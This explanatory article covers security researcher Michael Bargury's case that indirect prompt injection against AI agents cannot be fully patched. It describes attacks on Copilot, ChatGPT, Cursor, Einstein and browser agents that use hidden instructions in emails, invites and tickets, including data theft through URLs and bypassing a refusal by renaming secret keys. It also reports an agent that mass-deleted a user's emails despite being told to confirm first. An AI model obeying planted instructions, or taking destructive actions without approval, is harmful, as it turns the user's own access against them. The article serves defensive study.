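# Michael Bargury's argument that prompt injection cannot be fully patched

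## Michael Bargury and the attack he calls remote copilot execution

Michael Bargury is a computer security researcher who studies attacks on AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read data and act for a user. He argues that outsiders can hijack any agent that reads data from them, by hiding instructions in that data, and that no patch will end this. At the Black Hat USA security conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, he showed how a stranger could take control of Microsoft's office assistant with a single email, an attack he called remote copilot execution.

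Bargury once worked for Microsoft, whose Copilot he attacked. He was a senior architect in its Cloud Security CTO Office, where he founded and headed security product efforts in areas from internet-connected devices to confidential computing, according to *Michael Bargury*, a profile on the security news site Dark Reading. He then co-founded Zenity, an Israeli security company, in 2021 and became its chief technology officer. He has also led work on "low-code" security at OWASP, a community organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Low-code tools let office workers build applications from ready-made blocks, and he describes AI assistants in much the same terms. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, added a case study of his Copilot attack and eight techniques from Zenity's own catalogue, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks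 Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*.

Zenity sells protection against the kind of attack Bargury describes. Its software watches what an agent does and can block or alter actions that drift from the agent's purpose. The company raised $125 million for this business in August 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*). Microsoft also has a stake in Zenity, which announced an investment led by M12, Microsoft's venture fund, nine days before Bargury's main Copilot talk (Zenity, 2024). Later in 2024, Zenity cited the Black Hat research when it launched a security product for Copilot. This commercial interest probably matters less for the attack itself, since Microsoft acknowledged the vulnerabilities, than for Bargury's views on what customers should do about it. For example, he complained that outside security firms had to reverse-engineer Copilot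 to monitor it. That may well be a fair criticism, but his company also stood to gain if Microsoft acted on it.

### How an agent comes to follow a stranger's instructions

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces more text. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the application has fetched. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, but the software around it offers a list of functions, such as searching the company's files, searching the web or sending an email. The model outputs the name of a function and its inputs, and the software runs the function and adds the result to the context. This can repeat several times before the user sees an answer.

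Bargury described this process in Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), a blog post from Zenity's research arm. An ordinary program follows paths that its developers wrote in advance, bugs included, but an AI application has no complete set of such paths. It assembles what he calls a just-in-time application for each request, with the user's prompt as the specification and the available functions as building blocks. This application disappears once the user has an answer. He concedes that this is an abstraction, because nobody actually writes the program in code, but it makes the danger easier to see. If the text in the context determines what the program does, anyone who can add text to the context can help write the program.

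Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker puts instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page. The application adds the page's text to the user's request and sends both to the model. Because the model has been trained to follow instructions, it may mistake a sentence on the page for one. An attacker can hide that sentence from human readers with white text on a white background, but a plain text file also works. The instructions can also arrive in a shared document, in data that a tool returns, or in images, audio or video if the model accepts them.

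In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and may never see the attacker's text. The more familiar attack, in which users themselves talk a chatbot out of its rules, is what security researchers call direct prompt injection or a jailbreak. Bargury also uses "jailbreak" for the part of a planted message that gets the model to set aside its earlier instructions.

### The comparison with remote code execution

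Remote code execution (RCE) is among the most serious flaws software can have. It lets an attacker elsewhere on the network run code of their choosing on the victim's system. Bargury breaks RCE into three conditions and finds a counterpart for each in AI applications. He calls the result "remote copilot execution" and writes it as "~RCE".

| Condition | Remote code execution | Remote copilot execution | In Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 |
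|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data gets in | An outsider can put data into the application | An outsider can put data into the model's context | An email, a Teams message or a calendar invitation |
| The data acts as instructions | The application runs the data as code | The model follows the data as instructions | Planted text overrides the system prompt and the user's question |
| The instructions can do harm | The application's code can leak or delete data, for instance | The assistant's tools can do the same kind of thing | Searches of company data, control of the answers, plugins |

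An attack needs all three. If an assistant reads only what its user types, a stranger has no way to give it instructions. If it reads strangers' mail but can only write a summary, a stranger can corrupt the summary and perhaps mislead the reader, which is harmful but much less so than controlling the mailbox.

One might object to the comparison with remote code execution because Copilot did not run code in the ordinary sense. *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reports Bargury's answer that copilots do follow instructions, perform operations and combine those operations into larger ones. It makes little difference to the victim whether the instructions were in a programming language or in English, so the comparison holds up fairly well in terms of consequences.

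### One email, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In 2024 it could search a user's emails, Teams messages, calendar, contacts and stored files without plugins. It could also search the web through Bing, but it could read only the previews of the results and could not open the pages. Plugins could let it do more, such as send email, delete files or change customer records.

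Suppose an attacker sends a harmless-looking email to an employee of a company that uses Copilot, with instructions hidden in the message's underlying code. The employee does not have to open it. Later, the employee types "summarize my email", which was the first request that Microsoft's own templates suggested. Copilot gathers messages, including the attacker's, into its context. The model treats the hidden text as new instructions and follows them instead of the employee's request. According to Zenity Labs, the attacker could then control every decision to use a tool, every character of the answer and every source that Copilot cited.

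The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, though not the exact words, to send a message that Copilot will pick up. In the best-known demonstration, the attacker guessed that someone in the company would ask for a supplier's bank details. Copilot replied with the attacker's account number and cited a genuine company file as its source, so an employee who trusted the answer would pay the wrong account. The citation is important because Copilot offers citations to users as a reason to believe its answers.

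Bargury also had Copilot search for sensitive data and send it out through Bing searches. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) describes another case, in which Copilot presented a link to a fake Microsoft login page that would collect the victim's password.

These attacks depend on the victim to different degrees. The bank fraud fails if the employee calls the supplier to check the number, and the fake login page fails if nobody types a password into it. According to Bargury, the leak through Bing needs no such mistake, because the choice of what to search for can itself carry the data out. Researchers call an attack zero-click when it succeeds without any unsafe action by the victim, and asking an office assistant an ordinary question would not normally count as unsafe.

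Some of Bargury's demonstrations that week were not remote copilot execution. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, pointed out that several began with the attacker already inside the victim's email account. In one of them, Copilot imitated the victim's writing style so that the attacker could send hundreds of convincing emails to colleagues. Such attacks make an existing break-in worse, whereas the bank fraud and the fake login page needed no stolen account. Lazzaro also noted that all of these were proofs of concept and not evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot in such ways.

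### Ten safeguards and Microsoft's response

Bargury and his colleagues at Zenity counted ten separate security mechanisms inside Microsoft's Copilot, which scanned inputs, outputs and many of the steps between. He told Schwartz that Microsoft's people were "working really hard". According to Zenity, none of the ten stopped the attack, and neither did the security products that Microsoft sold alongside Copilot, at least as of 11 August 2024. Those products included Prompt Shields, a filter designed specifically to detect injected instructions.

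Bargury had reported the flaws to Microsoft privately. Phillip Misner, the company's head of AI incident detection and response, said that Microsoft appreciated the work and was cooperating with him on fixes. Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024) reports Misner's comment that abuse of AI after a compromise carries risks similar to those of other "post-compromise techniques", and that monitoring and prevention across a company's systems and identities help to limit it. This is a reasonable reply to the demonstrations that start from a stolen account, but it does not really address the emailed attack, where no account has been compromised and the employee's identity is genuine.

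Microsoft gave a fuller answer in July 2025, when it called indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of the way modern language models work. The company said it did not rely on blocking every injection. It aimed to design its systems so that an injection could succeed without doing harm, for instance by blocking known ways of sending private data to an attacker.

Researchers have kept finding routes that Microsoft had not yet blocked. Aim Labs, another security group, reported one called EchoLeak in January 2025, which Microsoft fixed. Willison (2025) explained in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the planted instructions made Copilot fetch private data and put it into the address of a link to the attacker's server. In 2026, the security company Varonis published details of three more Copilot flaws, each of which needed one click on a legitimate-looking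 link. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reported that Microsoft learned of the latest flaw in December 2025 and shipped patches on 18 August 2026, and that there was no sign attackers had used it.

### A flaw of the application

Bargury argues that remote copilot execution is "an application security vulnerability, not an LLM vulnerability". The attack works only because a language model follows text it should treat as data, but his reason is that the model is just one part of the application. The application's developers decide whether strangers' emails enter the context, which tools the model can call, and what happens to its output. Without a mailbox or tools, the same model would be just as vulnerable to injected instructions, but an attacker would have much less to gain.

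Microsoft makes a similar distinction. It considers an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend, because all text in a model's context is there to influence the output. The later Copilot flaws fit this view rather well. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes one of Varonis's finds, which combined a prompt injection with two conventional web bugs. Microsoft's engineers could fix the web bugs without changing the model.

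The classification can be taken too far, though. The middle condition, where data turns into instructions, does lie in the model's behaviour, and Bargury himself traces the problem to the lack of a strong boundary between data and instructions. His statement is perhaps best read as a claim about where developers can usefully intervene. They control what goes into the context and what the tools can do, but have much less control over how the model responds to a cleverly written email.

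### Where the comparison with code execution falls short

The main difference is what the attacker gains. An attacker who can run code on a machine can write new programs there, within the compromised software's permissions, while one who hijacks an assistant gets only the assistant's existing tools. Bargury told TechTarget, "I can do whatever Copilot is able to do on your behalf." If Copilot had no plugins, the attacker could read the user's data, search the web and deceive the user, but could not delete files. Two companies running the same assistant with the same weakness could therefore face quite different losses, depending on which plugins their employees had switched on.

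The timing also differs, because the emailed attack has no effect until the victim asks a question that brings the message into the context. An attacker who guesses that question wrong may wait indefinitely. A hijacked answer also leaves nothing installed on the victim's computer, although planted instructions may persist in an assistant with long-term memory. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, for marketing rather than theft. The instructions were meant to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources and favour them in later conversations.

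How much these differences matter depends on the agent's tools. Some agents can run commands on the user's computer, and Microsoft warns that an injected instruction could make them run an attacker's commands, possibly with all of the user's permissions. For these agents, remote copilot execution amounts to ordinary remote code execution.

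## Why he says prompt injection cannot be patched

Bargury made his case in pieces, across several blog posts and talks from 2024 onwards. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is useful only if it reads data from outside, and strangers write some of that data.
2. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, and nobody can trace which words in the stream caused an action.
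3. Training a model to refuse planted instructions, or telling it to refuse them, works only most of the time, so some input will always get past.
4. Attackers can keep trying until they find such an input.
5. Therefore, blocking the prompt they found leaves the class of attack open.

Zenity Labs wrote in 2024 that access to data makes an office assistant useful and also exposes it to attack. It is hard to limit the agent to trusted material because an inbox mixes trusted and untrusted text. In his notes on *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of design rules for agents, Bargury asked how anyone could tell the untrusted emails from the private ones. A message from a customer may be confidential and still contain an attack. He also doubted a suggestion that coding agents should filter what they read by author, because programmers do not sign most of their changes.

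### What worked against SQL injection

Bargury contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that programmers learned to prevent. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In the 1990s, many websites built these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a name in a search box. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead could change the command, and perhaps read or delete other people's records.

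The remedy for SQL injection was to separate commands from data. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, which the database receives separately and treats as a value to look up, whatever it says. Another method is to neutralise the special characters that would let the text act as a command. Zenity Labs' *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, which Bargury first published on his own blog in July 2025, describes how software can check that programmers have done this everywhere. A checking tool marks the places where users' text enters a program, the places where database commands run, and the functions that clean the text. It then looks for any path from entry to command that skips the cleaning. For some systems, engineers can prove that no such path exists. Bargury considers SQL injection solved as a technical problem, although organisations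 still have to apply the solution.

Nobody can fully trace how the text a language model reads affects what it does. If a log shows that an agent read a document and then searched the web, the log isn't enough to tell whether an instruction in the document prompted the search, or whether the search terms carry information from the document. Exact copies would be easy to spot, but models can also paraphrase, translate and summarise. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, made a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), saying that developers have no reliable way to give one part of a model's context authority over another.

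### Soft and hard boundaries

In the July 2025 post, Bargury distinguished soft boundaries from hard ones. A soft boundary depends on a model's behaviour. Examples include safety training, system instructions and AI filters that try to remove commands from a document. A hard boundary is a limit that ordinary software enforces outside the model, for example by removing a tool or blocking a type of address.

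Attackers can get past both hard and soft boundaries. To cross a hard boundary, they need a bug in the software, which a programmer can then correct. A soft boundary has no such bug to correct, because the model has learned from examples to refuse planted instructions and will respond differently to some wording that the examples did not cover. In Bargury's words, "There will always be a counter-example."

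He thinks soft boundaries have some use. In one of his examples, ChatGPT refused to store a false memory that he tried to plant through a Google Drive document. Developers can also add soft boundaries almost anywhere, whereas a hard boundary requires them to know the agent's whole environment.

His examples of hard boundaries came from products already on sale. Salesforce's Einstein, an assistant for sales staff, could look up customer records, but it displayed them in a fixed panel without passing them back to the model, so instructions hidden in a record could not reach it. Microsoft's Copilot did not display images in its answers. If it had, a hijacked assistant could have hidden private data in an image's address, as EchoLeak did with a link, and the data would have leaked as soon as the image loaded. ChatGPT did display images, but first checked that the model had not made up the address.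 Bargury also suggested that Microsoft could have stopped his 2024 leak through Bing by giving the search of company files to a component that could not search the web.

Hard boundaries make agents less useful. For example, Einstein's model cannot summarise customer records if it is not allowed to read them. Bargury compared imposing such boundaries to a surgeon removing a whole organ to be on the safe side. He complained that AI companies were abandoning such limits under commercial pressure, and cited Anthropic's earlier reluctance to let Claude browse the web.

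He also admitted that hard boundaries can have bugs. He said the protections in Einstein, Copilot and ChatGPT would each hold "until someone finds a bypass". This was probably a hint, because his team presented attacks on ChatGPT and Einstein less than three weeks later. The ChatGPT attack used image addresses that the product already trusted, according to Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data*. The Einstein attack worked where a customer had enabled an extra action from Salesforce's library, so the fixed panel evidently did not cover every route to the model.

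After a later attack, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses at all, but a researcher found a way around that rule too, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reported. The two kinds of boundary therefore differ less in practice than they do in Bargury's post. The difference still matters because closing a gap in OpenAI's address check works however the attacker words the prompt, while a filter that has learned to recognise one malicious prompt may miss the next.

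### How repeated attempts add up

In May 2025 Bargury attended a security research conference at OpenAI and asked its staff about deploying agents that can do real harm. His premise was that stopping 99.999% of injections would not keep attackers out. He recalled in *OAI Q&A on Security From AI* (2025) that the speaker said people should not deploy such agents, but hoped that research could eventually solve the problem completely.

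Some arithmetic shows why he worries about such a small remainder. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of attempts succeed. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the defence were a thousand times better, so that only 0.001% of attempts succeeded, the attacker would need 100,000 attempts for about the same chance. That may be feasible for someone with a program that writes and sends messages, although 100,000 strange emails to one employee would probably attract attention.

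Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and this can help either the attacker or the defender. If an attacker resends a failed message, it will often fail for the same reason, so a hundred copies may achieve little more than one. The average success rate can also hide differences between targets. If half of all assistants are immune and an attack works 2% of the time on the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts against one randomly chosen assistant have only about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that notices the early failures can also block the sender.

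But attackers learn from failure. They can buy the same assistant, practise on their own account and send the victim only a message that has already worked, so the victim's company sees one email rather than thousands. A message that works on one customer may also work on many others, because they all use the same model. The simple formula probably overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats one trick and understates the danger from one who experiments in private.

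### The demonstrations of August 2025

At Black Hat in August 2025, Bargury and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented a new set of attacks that Zenity called AgentFlayer. Bargury described them in *Pwn the Enterprise*, and SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* collected further replies from the companies.

| System | How the instructions got in | What the hijacked agent did | The company's response |
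|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, connected to Google Drive | A file that the attacker shared with the victim | Found secret keys in the victim's Drive and sent them out; stored false memories that affected later conversations | Fixed; OpenAI paid $1,111 |
| Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents | Emails to a customer-service agent | Revealed its tools and sent out a customer database | Fixed; Microsoft paid $8,000 |
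| Cursor, a coding assistant, connected to the task tracker Jira | A support request that became a Jira ticket | Collected credentials from a developer's computer and sent them out | Called it a known issue and advised users to connect only trusted sources |
| Salesforce Einstein | A public web form that created a customer case | Changed customers' email addresses so that their mail went through the attacker's server | Said it fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025 |
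| Google Gemini | An email or calendar invitation | Gave the user a fake login link or the attacker's bank details | Closed the report; later said new layered defences fix this type of issue |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email or calendar invitation | Gave the user a fake login link | Closed the report |

Bargury classed the attacks on ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor and Einstein as zero-click. He called the Gemini and Copilot attacks one-click, because they still needed the victim to make a mistake. The Copilot Studio target was Zenity's own copy of a customer-service agent used by the consultancy McKinsey, so no real McKinsey data leaked. But Zenity also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that outsiders could reach over the internet.

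Zenity said that the companies had declined to fix any of the flaws except those in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio. But Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed its flaw nearly a month before the talk, although in the reply that Bargury published, Salesforce said only that engineers were working on it. Google said that criminals rarely used prompt injection.

In his list, Bargury defined "fixed" narrowly, as "injection we used no longer works". He did not think this solved the problem, because an attacker could give the same instructions in other words, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). For example, Cursor refused when Zenity's Marina Simakov asked it directly to find secret keys, but complied when she asked for them under a harmless name.

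Copilot is even better evidence, because Microsoft had had a year to respond. Bargury reported that the attacks from 2024 still worked, and he demonstrated one of them again using a calendar invitation instead of an email. This fits his prediction that blocking individual prompts would not stop this class of attack. He did not publish how many attempts his team needed in either year, so it is unclear how much harder the attacks had become.

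### From "vulnerability class" to "design choice"

If a fix stops only one wording of an attack, "vulnerability" may not be the right name for the problem. Bargury has used the word inconsistently. In August 2024 he introduced remote copilot execution as "a new vulnerability class" while already arguing that it would never be fully solved.

By April 2025 he had turned against the term. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he wrote of the underlying weakness, "It's not a bug, it's a design choice." He argued that companies decide how much power to give an agent, and their customers bear the risk. When a company announces that it has fixed an injection, customers may wrongly think they are safe. He therefore objected to the usual practice of reporting each successful prompt privately and waiting for a patch. He wanted researchers to show such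 prompts publicly to demonstrate the risk, and to reserve vulnerability reports for flaws in an agent's architecture.

In March 2026, when his company announced PleaseFix, a group of attacks on AI-controlled web browsers, Bargury again used the word "vulnerability", calling the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" (Zenity, 2026). The abstract of a conference talk from the same year, *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), describes the browsers' risky features as design choices, not vulnerabilities, but then presents PleaseFix as a new vulnerability class.

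His practical conclusion has stayed much the same, so the change is mostly one of emphasis. "Vulnerability" suggests that the maker should fix the problem for its customers, whereas "design choice" suggests that it should have built a less powerful agent or been more open about the danger. "Inherent vulnerability" combines the two meanings, which is a little confusing in an announcement that also credits Perplexity, the maker of one of the browsers, with fixing the underlying problem in its product. The two statements are compatible only if the model's tendency to follow planted text is inherent and Perplexity fixed what the browser then allowed the agent to do.

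### How far the argument goes

The weakest step in Bargury's argument is his claim that a soft boundary can always be bypassed. He does not prove it, and it does not follow merely from models being statistical. A model that ignored every document would never obey an instruction planted in one, but it would be useless, so the claim has to be that no model can be both useful and perfectly safe. The many successful attacks make this plausible but do not prove it for every future model.

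Two mathematical papers from 2026 go some of the way. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, considered filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They proved, with a computer-checked proof, that no such filter can have all of these properties:

- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It treats similar prompts similarly.
- It makes every result safe.

In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe if the score is below some threshold. The filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, including those just under the threshold. Because it must treat similar prompts similarly, it also has to leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the threshold, which is no longer safe. With a further assumption about how steeply the danger rises, a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through. The proof does not cover filters that simply reject suspicious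 messages, nor does it cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists or human review.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) come closer to Bargury's own reasoning in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They asked how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using the numbers a model uses to represent it. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible test has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best test is still wrong 1% of the time. They concluded that a model that handles both kinds of text the same way cannot by itself guarantee perfect protection.

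This only partly supports Bargury's second premise. The overlap is obvious for single words, because a model starts with the same numbers for "send" whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has changed those numbers. Their standard of perfection is also unusual, because it requires a model's decisions about tools to stay exactly the same when someone rewrites a text without changing its meaning. A model could fail that test because its odds of using a tool changed slightly, even if the change gave an attacker nothing of value.

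Even if a bypass always exists, finding it may take a long time. In 2024 Bargury estimated that his team could replace a blocked prompt in minutes, or a few hours at most. Some defences have since become harder to bypass. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* judged that OpenAI's URL checks had made attacks more complex but had not solved data leaks. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, found that greater capability did not by itself make models robust. But if each working prompt took an attacker several weeks to find, most people's inboxes would not be worth attacking. Bargury replies that hackers do not care what happens most of the time, which is true of a determined spy but less so of a criminal looking for easy money.

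The argument applies to models, not to every system that contains one. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude systems in which separate software decides whether a tool may run, and Bargury's hard boundaries work on the same principle. Perplexity added one to its browser, Comet, after Zenity used a calendar invitation to make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them out. The new code prevented the agent from opening local files, whatever its instructions. The first version missed one way of writing a file's address, and Perplexity corrected it on the day of the report, according to Zenity. An attacker might still hijack the model, but could no longer use this route to the files.

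Comet can do most of its work without opening local files, so Perplexity gave up fairly little. An email assistant, however, has to read email. Its developers can restrict what it does afterwards, for example by preventing it from sending anything to a new address, but that will also block some messages the user wanted to send.

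## Promptware, hijacked insiders and his advice to defenders

Bargury thinks the way companies deal with malware is a good model for dealing with prompt injection if they cannot patch it. In the August 2024 post from Zenity Labs on remote copilot execution, he used the word "promptware" for content with hidden malicious instructions. He found the word useful because people already have expectations about malware. Companies assign staff and money to fighting it, and nobody expects to get rid of it for good.

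He drew his main lesson from the history of antivirus software. Early products compared each file with a list of known malicious files, so attackers could evade them by altering a file. Security companies then moved towards endpoint detection and response (EDR), which works deep inside a computer's operating system and monitors what programs do. If a program starts encrypting all of a user's documents, EDR can stop it even if nobody has seen that program before.

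Bargury wanted the same change for AI agents, with security teams watching how Copilot behaves after it reads an email rather than trying to list every prompt that could hijack it. To do this, they would need a detailed view of what happens inside Microsoft 365 and a way to intervene there. He expected little from products that scan an assistant's inputs and outputs for bad words.

The comparison is imperfect because a hijacked agent is the same agent that does the user's legitimate work. EDR can single out a malicious program and stop it because the operating system records which program opened which file. A hijacked agent's log may show only that it searched for some invoices and then opened a web page, so a monitor has to assess whether those actions fit what the user asked for. If the monitor uses another AI model to do this, it is itself a soft boundary.

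Bargury also wrote that a stranger's email with hidden instructions should never enter Copilot's context. To keep such emails out, a company would probably have to recognise them first, an approach he considered hopeless.

### Other researchers' promptware

In the same month, the computer scientist Ben Nassi and his colleagues used the same word with a somewhat different meaning. In *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) defined "PromptWare" as an input that combines a jailbreak with commands that make the model attack the application it serves. They tested the idea on applications they had built. In one test, an email put an assistant into an endless loop, which ran up charges for calls to the model. In another, an attacker who knew nothing about how a shop's chatbot worked instructed the model to study its surroundings, list valuable assets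 and possible attacks, then choose an attack and carry it out. The chatbot changed the shop's database tables in a way that could have given the attacker a discount.

The attacker in the shop example is the customer typing into the chatbot, whereas Bargury had in mind a stranger whose message reaches an employee's assistant. The group later used the word "promptware" more broadly. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) applied it even to early tricks that made chatbots insult people.

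In 2026 Nassi and others, including the security writer Bruce Schneier, divided promptware attacks into seven stages. Security researchers call such a sequence a kill chain because a defender can stop the attack by breaking any link it depends on. The examples below come from *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) and a shorter essay of the same title on Schneier on Security.

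| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The instructions enter the model's context | A calendar invitation with instructions in its title |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would normally refuse | An email that gave an assistant a role to play |
| Reconnaissance | The model works out what data and tools it can reach | The shop chatbot of 2024 |
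| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | Instructions saved in ChatGPT's long-term memory |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | ChatGPT repeatedly fetched commands from a GitHub page |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other applications or people | A worm that copied itself into outgoing emails |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | Google Assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user |

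Attackers can skip stages. For example, they don't need a jailbreak if the planted text contains only instructions the agent would follow anyway. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies, and none included all seven stages. The number with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026.

That trend probably overstates how much the attacks have changed. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the count partly reflects what researchers chose to show. The definition of persistence is also loose. It includes a malicious email that simply stays in the inbox until the assistant reads it again, which means Bargury's first Copilot email also counts as persistent.

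Schneier and his co-authors reached much the same practical conclusion as Bargury. They said that nobody can fix prompt injection in current language models, so defenders should assume that the first stage will succeed and try to break the attack chain at a later stage.

### Whether to report each successful prompt

Bargury also uses the malware comparison to argue against reporting each successful prompt privately. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he wrote that researchers share new malware publicly as soon as possible, rather than reporting each piece to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a patch. He also wrote that nobody says malware is "fixed" because one sample is on a blocklist. He made an exception for flaws in an agent's architecture, because companies sometimes make risky choices without realising it.

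But Bargury touched on a difference when he added that people share "rather its hash". A hash is a short fingerprint that lets a defender recognise a file but does not let anyone run it. A published prompt is the attack itself, and anyone can copy it. Sharing only the prompt's hash would be safe but almost useless, because changing one word would produce a different hash. Bargury would presumably answer that attackers can find another prompt within a day anyway, but this argument is weaker for products that have become harder to hijack.

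Joseph Thacker, who hunts for software bugs in return for rewards, agreed in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that the injection is rarely the thing to fix, but he wanted more reports. He estimated that about 95% of the time, the real bug is what the application lets the model do after an injection. If an email assistant can leak data by loading an image, sending a message or opening a web address, Thacker would report three bugs, because each needs its own fix. He complained that companies often reject such reports as duplicates because they all have "prompt injection" in the title.

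The remaining 5% of cases have no such fix. One of Thacker's examples is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who plants text in the logs could make it ignore a real break-in. A person could check every log entry, but then the system would be unnecessary.

Thacker and Bargury agree more than their titles suggest. An assistant that loads any image specified in the model's output has an architectural flaw, so Bargury would also report the flaw. They would probably disagree about a prompt that hijacks an agent in a way its maker already knows about. Bargury would publish that prompt as a demonstration.

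OpenAI (2026) announced a reward programme for safety problems that need not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also less reliable attacks that could still be worth repeating.

### The agent as an insider

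Bargury said his 2024 demonstration with the fake login page used Copilot as a "malicious insider" for phishing. In security, a malicious insider is someone, such as an employee, who misuses legitimate access. Companies find insiders hard to catch because many of their defences are designed to detect people without authorised access.

A hijacked agent causes a similar problem because it uses the victim's own account and permissions. Its activity in the company's systems looks like an authorised user opening permitted files, with no stolen password or login from an unfamiliar country. The attacker's message also stops being treated as external. Bargury said in Security Magazine's *Prioritizing security while adopting AI agents* (2025) that an email or Teams message from outside "ends up being internal data".

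The comparison is less apt on motive. A disloyal employee may have a grudge or need money and will still be disloyal tomorrow, while a hijacked agent has no such motive and will usually go back to normal work without the planted text. An older computer science term, "confused deputy", fits better. It describes a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who has none.

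An agent can also act against its user without being hijacked by an attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began mass-deleting her emails anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Keeping strangers' messages away from the agent would not have helped her. A hard boundary might have helped in both cases, because if the agent cannot delete email without the user's approval, it matters much less why it tries.

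### PleaseFix

The most detailed recent example of Bargury's argument is PleaseFix, Zenity's group of attacks on browser agents. The name comes from ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to get people to paste a harmful command into their computers. In PleaseFix, the attacker tricks the agent instead of a person.

The first published case, in March 2026, was the calendar invitation that made Perplexity's Comet send out local files. The invitation looks like an ordinary meeting, and the user asks Comet to accept it. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, hidden text in the invitation sends Comet to the attacker's website for further instructions. In a second version, Comet uses the password manager 1Password, which the user has left unlocked, to take over the user's whole password vault.

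Zenity calls the technique "intent collision". The agent treats the user's genuine request and the attacker's instructions as parts of one task. It can also complete the user's request, so the user sees the meeting accepted and has no reason to be suspicious.

Browsers normally limit this kind of damage through the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A malicious page in one tab cannot read the user's email in the next. But an agent can read the malicious page and then open the user's email, because it works across all the sites where the user is logged in. Bargury told CTech, in *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, that AI browsers "dismantle the security boundary that browsers have relied on for decades".

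In August 2026, he and his colleague Stav Cohen presented attacks on five products at Black Hat.

| Browser agent | How the instructions got in | What the hijacked agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email, read when the user asked for a summary of the inbox | Copied the user's Gmail, shared the whole Google Drive and took over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A comment under a post on X | Sent phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts; ordered goods on Amazon for the attacker |
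| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation | Sent out local files and took over the password store |
| Gemini in Chrome | False entries planted in the browser's history | Deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | False entries planted in the browser's history | Leaked the user's private browsing history |

Zenity also got Comet and Gemini to hand over control of the user's computer, by way of developer tools already running on it.

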